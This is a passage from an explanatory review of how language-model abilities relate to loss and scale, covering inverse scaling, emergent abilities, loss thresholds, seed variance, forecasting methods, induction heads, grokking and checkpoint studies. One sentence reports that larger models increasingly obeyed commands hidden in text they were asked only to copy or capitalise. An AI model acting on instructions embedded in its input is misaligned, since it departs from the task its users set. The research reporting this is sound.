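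These laws require a new model's scores on easier tests to forecast its score on a difficult task. They are therefore stronger evidence that abilities are related to one another than that loss predicts ability.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Lower loss does not always mean greater ability, because larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on tasks that people find easy. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, with prizes of up to $100,000. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize. The entries were tested on models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. In each winning task, people agreed with the intended answers to at least 98% of the questions they checked.

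The researchers identified four likely causes:

| Cause | Example of a task | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of familiar text | End a well-known saying with a different word | Give the familiar ending |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Decide whether a logical conclusion is valid | Reject a valid argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | Answer a question containing "not" | Answer as if the "not" were missing |
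| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which wise bets always won | Judge the bet by its result |

The first two causes follow directly from training on human text. A model that gets better at predicting web text also gets better at predicting its clichés and common errors. These failures occur because predicting text differs from following an instruction, and lowering the loss can widen that difference.

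However, several of the trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. They fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt removed the steady decline on the other four.

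Wei and colleagues suggest that small models answer at random, medium-sized models solve an easier task that resembles the real one, and large models identify the intended task. On several tasks where scores recovered, the largest PaLM model still scored no better than the smallest.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the logic task, but on the altered sayings it scored below chance and lower than every GPT-3 model. In another task, models had to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying commands hidden in them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations and then got worse, as models became better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

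The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse, so it can't show how common such tasks are. Eleven of the 99 entries won, and several of the trends later reversed. The results are therefore poor evidence against a general link between loss and ability, though they are good evidence that a trend on a single task can change direction in larger models, for better or worse.

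### How data changes the link

The link between loss and ability depends heavily on the training data. For example, two models might be tested on text that is 98% ordinary web pages and 2% mathematics. One has a loss of 2.00 on the web pages and 1.20 on the mathematics. The other, trained on more mathematics, has losses of 2.01 and 0.71. Both have an average loss of 1.984, but the second typically gives the right mathematical token a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.30 for the first. A developer who cares about mathematics would prefer the second model.

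Lourie, Hu and Cho found that which models score higher at a given loss can depend on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on the RedPajama collection scored higher than models trained on C4 at the same loss on web text. At the same loss on computer code, the C4 models scored higher. A likely reason is that C4 contains less code, so a model trained on it must be better in other respects to reach the same loss on code.

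The correlations Huang and colleagues found were also much weaker when the text did not match the skill, such as when they compared loss on code with general knowledge scores. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, their scores correlated more strongly with loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with loss on either alone.

Developers use this by choosing data for the abilities they want. Meta reduced the share of over-represented web topics such as arts and entertainment in Llama 3's training data, and made the final mixture about 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code. It also tried adding the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, apparently because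 the larger model had learned enough from the rest of its data.

Training on material that closely resembles a test can also raise the score without improving the broader ability. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training data raised its scores on multiple-choice tests by more than 10 points but did not change its score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answers itself. In their own study, they left the Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because those models had probably seen benchmark problems during pretraining.

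Loss and ability are much more closely linked when models learn from the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that such models have the same abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their work on small-scale experiments. If it holds generally, a model that reaches a lower loss through a better architecture should have the same abilities as a larger model with that loss, while a model trained on different data can have different abilities.

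Premise 2 is therefore well supported for broad averages, especially among base models trained on similar data. Loss on text from one field also predicts average ability in that field well, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will pass a particular test. Developers can forecast this better by measuring progress on the test itself or on worked solutions to similar problems, though even these forecasts are least reliable when all the smaller models score near chance.

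## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a chart of scores against compute, the scores for such an ability stay near chance across several model sizes and then rise well above it. Extending the flat part of the line would not predict the rise, so forecasts of ability are least reliable when every small model scores near chance.

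Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases from published results, including these:

| Task | Models near chance | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3 with 13 billion (2 × 10²² operations) |
| The same arithmetic | Smaller versions of Google's LaMDA | LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³ operations) |
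| MMLU exam questions | Models of about 10 billion or fewer (10²² operations) | Models of 70 to 280 billion (3 to 5 × 10²³ operations) |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3 and Chinchilla at every size | PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations) |

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the last task. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective caused the low score, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM also reads in one direction and predicts the next token, but its largest version beat chance. A model's failure at one scale is therefore weak evidence that its design can't do the task at any scale.

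The scale at which an ability appears can vary. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower it, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, helped by more training tokens and better-filtered text. The charts also have wide gaps between model sizes. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so gradual improvement over that range would look like a single step.

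### The effect of the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of a correct token raised to the tenth power, as in the earlier problem with ten steps of reasoning:

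| Chance that each token is correct | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. If the loss on each token falls with model size N as (c/N)^a, where c and a are constants, the chance of getting all n tokens right is

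e^(−n × (c/N)^a)

The result of this formula changes smoothly with model size, but when n is large, it stays close to zero over a wide range of sizes before it rises.

A test with few questions makes an ability seem to appear more suddenly. If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model that gets each token right half the time will answer about one question in 1,024 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it seems unable to do the task at all.

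Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped at the largest size. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

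"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the reported cases. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had marked by hand appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. These are among the most common metrics in BIG-Bench, so they would account for many of the cases anyway. In a more direct test, the paper rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

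Finally, the researchers deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability. They trained small image-compression networks of different sizes, and the larger networks reconstructed photographs with steadily less error. But when the researchers counted only the reconstructions with error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they did not conclude that language models have none. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that the analysis was responsible. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose scores were flat. But they pointed out that this improvement could not be used to predict the scale at which the scores would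 start to rise.

Smooth improvement in a continuous metric can also be misleading. If a model knows nothing about a four-option question and gives a random option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns to give every option 0.25, the score improves to 0.75, although the model still knows nothing about the answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The Brier score improved early but was no better than guessing until accuracy began to rise. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until then. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may likewise have come from spreading probability more evenly across the options.

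*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when measuring probabilities instead of accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

Snell and colleagues add that in many practical settings people care about the all-or-nothing measure. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For a user, the change from 0.001 to 0.90 in the table above turns a useless tool into a useful one. The smoother measure helps explain and forecast that change but doesn't make it less important.

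### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues suggest that researchers should have been plotting benchmark scores against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner.

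Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on MMLU, C-Eval, the mathematics problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on these four. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

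This would explain why abilities seem to need a minimum model size. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.1 on the Chinchilla data. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 12 billion parameters to reach that loss, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens needs fewer than 4 billion. If developers all trained on 300 billion tokens, as many did after GPT-3, they would see the ability appear at about 12 billion parameters and might conclude that smaller models can't have it.

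The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own text and tokenizer. Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below it, so the curve bends rather than jumps. It is unclear why the bend comes at the same loss for exam questions and mathematics problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are harder than the other eight, but for multiple-choice exams, the model may also have to learn to answer in the required format. They caution that reducing the loss further may not produce more thresholds like this one.

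### Differences between random seeds

Nearly all these comparisons use one model of each size. But training involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines the starting parameters and often the order of the data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

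At many model sizes, the scores split into two groups, with few in between. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not. As the models grew, the share of them that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high once more models succeeded than failed.

Training only one model of each size can make steady progress look like a sudden jump or a decline. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and that a model scores 90 if it learns the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The average score then rises steadily, from 9 to 27, 45, 63 and 81. But a developer who trains one model of each size might get 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90, and report a sudden new ability at the fourth size. Another might get 0, 90, 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability declined at the third size. On a counting task,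 Zhao and colleagues found that the average score really did fall over some range of sizes, because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

The split remained when each answer was scored by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so it was not a product of the metric. There was also a true minimum size. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. That was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so the size at which one series of models suddenly improves can be a poor estimate of the smallest size that can learn the skill.

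Training a large language model many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored around 25% or higher. Guessing gives 25%, so the copies near 0% were failing to produce a valid answer. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether models learn the answer format. It also retrains only part of a finished model, which differs from pretraining.

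In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence to ordinary pretraining, though with small models. They used ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The larger models also tended to learn the task earlier in training.

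These results qualify the idea of a loss threshold, because they show that models with nearly the same loss can differ in whether they have a particular ability. The Qwen copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results split into two groups. Du and colleagues trained only one model at each of their three main sizes, so they could not have seen such differences. Nobody has measured how large these differences are in the biggest models, which companies normally train only once.

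### Sharp, predictable and real

People arguing about emergence often confuse three questions: whether an ability changes sharply with scale, whether anyone could have predicted the change, and whether the change reflects something new in the model.

Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends on what researchers measure. The GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved sharply when scored by whole answers and smoothly when scored by tokens, and both descriptions are correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines emergence by the series of models, the tasks and the metric, so a claim of emergence that omits any of them is incomplete.

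A sharp change can be predictable. If researchers can forecast that the chance of a correct token will rise from 0.8 to 0.99, they can also forecast the leap in the accuracy of ten-token answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the chance of success changed gradually, but nobody could have predicted whether the next model would succeed.

Whether a change is real depends on how the model produces its answers. For example, it might stop relying on remembered sums and start carrying digits. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves the word "emergence" for internal reorganisation that allows a simpler description of the model's behaviour. A jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly at a different scale, their average rises smoothly, as in the quantization model. And a steep rise in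 the share of whole answers that are correct may come only from slightly better predictions of each token.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the word "mirage" to describe the sharpness and unpredictability of the gains. They did not dispute that the largest GPT-3 model could add four-digit numbers far better than the smallest. That improvement matters more to the scaling hypothesis than the shape of the curve, because the strong form of the hypothesis requires larger models to gain abilities, whether suddenly or gradually. The shape matters mostly to people who have to prepare for the next model.

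### Predicting emergence

One way to predict an ability is to measure it more finely while models still rarely succeed. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes letting a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, then estimating its success rate from the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts gets a score above zero, and researchers can follow how the score grows with scale. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will soon pick the right option.

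The measures that Patel and colleagues take from worked solutions can be used even when a model solves no problems, because it may still give a high probability to the crucial steps. Applied to early checkpoints, these measures forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. Ruan and colleagues made forecasts from models' scores on easier tests and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models alone.

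Snell and colleagues worked on the hardest case, in which every available model is at chance. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task lets weaker models beat chance, and that more examples extend this to weaker models still. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples, n.
2. For each n, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise.
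3. Fit a curve to these losses, of the form k × (log n)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. The forecasts worked with models trained on less compute than the ability needed to appear: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and only about 2 times less on the other two.

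A margin of 0.1 is generous, because 4.3 times more compute at that scale lowers the loss of a well-proportioned model by only about 0.07, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. Someone who guessed that MMLU scores were about to rise might therefore have passed the same test. Many of Snell and colleagues' errors were much smaller than 0.1, though, so their method is probably better than such a guess. They also applied it to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

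Snell and colleagues note that their forecasts extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI's forecast, however, covered only problems that small models sometimes solved. Whether a model learns a skill can also depend on its random seed, so a forecast for a single large model would have to include the chance of failure. Howe reduced this uncertainty in small models by monitoring each training run for an internal component that forms before the ability does (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026).

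All of these methods can forecast an ability only if someone has chosen it in advance and written a test for it. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance, and these were obvious candidates to watch. But they also thought it likely that nobody knew the full range of tasks a model could perform from a prompt.

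## How abilities appear during a single training run

Researchers can study whether abilities grow gradually or suddenly by following one model through its checkpoints, so that only the amount of training changes. Comparisons between finished models can't settle the question, because the models are often far apart in size and each starts from a different random seed.

### How checkpoint studies work

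In the simplest kind of study, researchers give every checkpoint the same test and plot the score against the number of training tokens. They can also look inside the model by probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's internal values. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. In patching, researchers replace some internal values with values from another forward pass and check whether the output changes, which is better evidence that those values affect the output. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses the term "developmental interpretability" for research on how a model's internal mechanisms form during training.

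This research depends on public checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Researchers can also reconstruct the text used at each step, so they can check what a model had trained on before an ability appeared.

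The OLMo models extend this to larger sizes and longer training. The Allen Institute released all the intermediate checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in *Olmo 3*, along with the training data. A separate series of checkpoints covers early training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of these, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000.

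A gradual change can look sudden even when checkpoints are closely spaced. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) apart, so a change that takes 500 steps may look instantaneous. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a model whose training was planned to end there, because the learning rate is still high at the checkpoint.

### Models of different sizes at equal perplexity

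*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of six of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same training data and tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in the prompt, average accuracy depended on a checkpoint's perplexity and hardly at all on the model's size, much as Du and colleagues found with loss.

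The models also learned to predict individual tokens in a similar order. Xia and colleagues looked for tokens whose perplexity had stopped changing after the first 10% of training, which were mostly prepositions, punctuation and the like. When a token's perplexity had levelled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it had also levelled off in the larger models, but the smaller models were still improving on many tokens that the 175-billion-parameter model had finished learning.

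The team then generated text that the smallest model rated as more probable than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but often made no sense. In one passage, the narrator wakes a sleeping husband and then finds that the narrator is still asleep. Early in training, every model gave such text higher probabilities as it learned. The larger models later lowered those probabilities, but the smallest did not. Small models had apparently learned grammar well, and further training mostly added other kinds of knowledge.

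On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, finished models seem to improve suddenly with size. Average accuracy on these tasks rose steeply but continuously across checkpoints once perplexity fell below about 8 (a loss of 2.1), although scores on individual tasks fluctuated a lot. Xia and colleagues found no sudden change in anything they examined. They provide good evidence about the average behaviour of models trained on the same data, but they tested only multiple-choice tasks and warn that averages may conceal what happens in each task.

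### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in a language model involves a circuit for continuing repeated text. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads. For every token, a head gives weights, called its attention pattern, to that token and the ones before it, and takes in information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights.

An induction head is the second of two heads that work together. Suppose a passage begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the model has to predict what follows:

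1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's internal values a record of the token before it. The values for "sat" now include the information that "cat" came before.
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head searches for a position with a record of "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

The same circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it is a general method rather than a table of memorised phrases. It also shows how a model can do in-context learning, which means using information from its prompt without changing its parameters.

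For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, since the model has much more text to draw on at the later position. This difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

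Induction heads formed in the same short period. The loss curve has its only bump there, a small one where the loss briefly falls faster instead of flattening steadily. Repetition is common enough in text for this one circuit to affect the average loss over all tokens, whereas learning arithmetic would not visibly change it. In the largest models, the whole change took place 1% to 2% of the way through training. If it comes at the same point in Pythia, only one of the regular checkpoints falls within it.

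The new circuit made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After the circuit formed, the models' loss on "Potter" went up because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer transformers, which can't combine two heads in sequence, never showed the sudden gain. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token, one-layer models showed the gain too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also reports that loss fell suddenly when the circuit formed in transformers trained on a simple labelling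 task.

The evidence is weaker for large models because the team had only about 15 checkpoints per run and did not remove any heads. Induction heads and better in-context learning might both result from something else, such as the model learning to pass information between layers. The constant difference of 0.4 could also hide later progress, since the loss at the 50th token keeps falling.

A single task can depend on several mechanisms that appear at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers on sequences of numbers, cut into labelled segments and mixed together. When a label came up again, the model had to resume the right sequence. The models learned to continue a resumed sequence long before they could use the label to predict the first entry after it, and they used separate circuits for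 the two. Similarly, OLMo checkpoints could continue a translation well before they could reliably start one. A test that required the whole answer would have shown no progress until the later mechanism appeared.

### Grokking and hidden progress

An ability can also develop inside a network before any test detects it. The clearest evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones.

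In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. For division among the numbers 0 to 96, they trained a network on half of the equations, with every number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but it did little better than chance on the others until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right.

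Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By analysing the finished network, they found that it adds by rotation:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number.
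2. It combines the points for a and b into one at the angle 2πk(a + b)/113. Full turns make no difference, so the sum wraps around at 113 automatically.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1, its maximum, when c is correct.

For any single k, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer gets the maximum from all five. When the team removed the part of the network's internal values that carried these five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

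Knowing the method allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure it at every stage of training. They calculated the loss with only the five waves kept, and the loss on the training pairs with the five waves removed. Training went through three phases, measured here in epochs, or passes through the training set:

| Epochs | Change inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
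| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually replaces memorised answers on the training pairs | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remaining memorised answers disappear | Rises suddenly to almost 100% |

The sudden rise came after the network had learned the method. The final phase depends on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Once rotation and memorisation both give the right answers, weight decay favours rotation because it works with smaller parameters. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks did not grok within the training time.

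This is a clear example of steady progress behind a sudden result, but such progress is hard to find in practice. The team could measure it only because they had already identified the five waves in the finished network, and they could not predict when the accuracy would jump. Pretraining is also very different from grokking, because a language model reads most of its text once or a few times. With enough training data, the networks in these experiments improved on the training and new pairs together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so grokking depends heavily on how researchers set up the training.

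### Sudden gains in grammar

The internal change itself is abrupt in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random seeds and looked for attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They measured how well the heads' attention patterns matched the grammar of newspaper sentences.

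In every run, these heads formed within a short period between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the models suddenly improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The changes remained sharp on continuous measures, so the choice of metric can't explain them.

To find out whether the heads caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, neither the heads nor the sudden gain in grammar appeared. Rewarding this attention lowered the loss early on but produced a worse model in the end. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers suggest that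 the grammar heads compete with other useful strategies, so an ability that appears early can delay or weaken another.

### Abilities that appear at random times

Induction heads and BERT's grammar heads appeared at about the same point in every run. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation among their small Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. They gave the models four tasks:

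- **Copying:** complete the second appearance of a long string.
- **Repetition:** finish a word that appeared earlier in the prompt.
- **Pattern completion:** give the next number in a numbered list.
- **Identifying a person:** after a sentence that mentions John and Mary, and says that John gave something away, name Mary as the person who received it.

Each task consisted of one example. The researchers counted an ability as acquired at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's top prediction. Models of the same size acquired the same ability at very different times, but larger models acquired it earlier on average on all four tasks. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump.

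The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns. For copying, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus, one on the previous token and one on the token to be copied. To test whether such changes were responsible, the team copied attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one:

1. Take the first checkpoint that succeeds and the one just before it, which fails.
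2. Run the prompt through the successful checkpoint and record each head's attention pattern.
3. Run the same prompt through the failing checkpoint, replace one head's pattern with the recorded one, and note how much the probability of the correct token changes. Repeat this for every head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

This raised the probability of the correct token in the earlier checkpoint and closed most of the gap. Replacing more heads had a larger effect, so the ability did not depend on any single head. Everything else in the earlier checkpoint stayed the same, including the information each head passes on from a token, so the main problem had been that its heads did not attend to the right tokens.

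This is good causal evidence about the last step in acquiring the ability. It doesn't show that everything except attention was in place much earlier in training, because the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. The researchers also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same example they used to measure the result.

Artificial tasks offer a possible reason for the long waits. In one, a transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right three bits for another output. Tasks in which each output depended on about half of the original bits were the hardest. This may be because the model had more combinations to search, since there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight.

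Longer inputs made the search harder. In another task, each output depended on a few neighbouring cells in an earlier row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct cells, learning began after about 100 steps. More attention heads also helped in both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. That could explain why larger language models tend to acquire abilities earlier, although the experiments on Pythia did not test this directly.

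All the Pythia models were small, and the abilities were elementary. The use of single examples also matters, because different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many examples would rise less abruptly than the score for one. In the 410-million-parameter models, pairs of copying examples shared an average of 23% of their important heads, compared with 5% expected by chance, so even copying seems to involve partly separate components.

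### Checkpoints of larger models

In larger models, some abilities disappear and return. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions written so that a shortcut and a real solution give different answers. In one test, the prompt contained subtractions and additions whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the calculation answers 8.

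After 2.17 trillion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of such questions right. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. The model had switched between calculating and continuing the pattern. It had probably not forgotten how to subtract, because its scores on ordinary tests, including math word problems, stayed stable throughout. Similar swings occurred on several other tests and in a second model family, Apertus.

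One more training step hardly changed the model's answers, even with a high learning rate, so the swings were not brief disturbances from individual steps. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shortcuts compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which one the model uses. The larger model used the general method more often, but it still switched back and forth on harder tasks.

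Baherwani and colleagues assumed that an ability stays once it has appeared, and their checks supported this on their own tasks. The OLMo results show that the assumption doesn't always hold, especially when a prompt encourages a shortcut. They also show how much researchers can miss if they test only a few checkpoints.

Other changes come late in training and only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, the accuracy of Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. This link was largely absent from smaller models.

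Despite this irregularity, models acquire many skills in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. The study used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens. The models first learned to copy, then to make simple changes to words and find facts in a passage, then to use logic and simple world knowledge, and finally to do arithmetic with several steps. The average correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks was 0.81.
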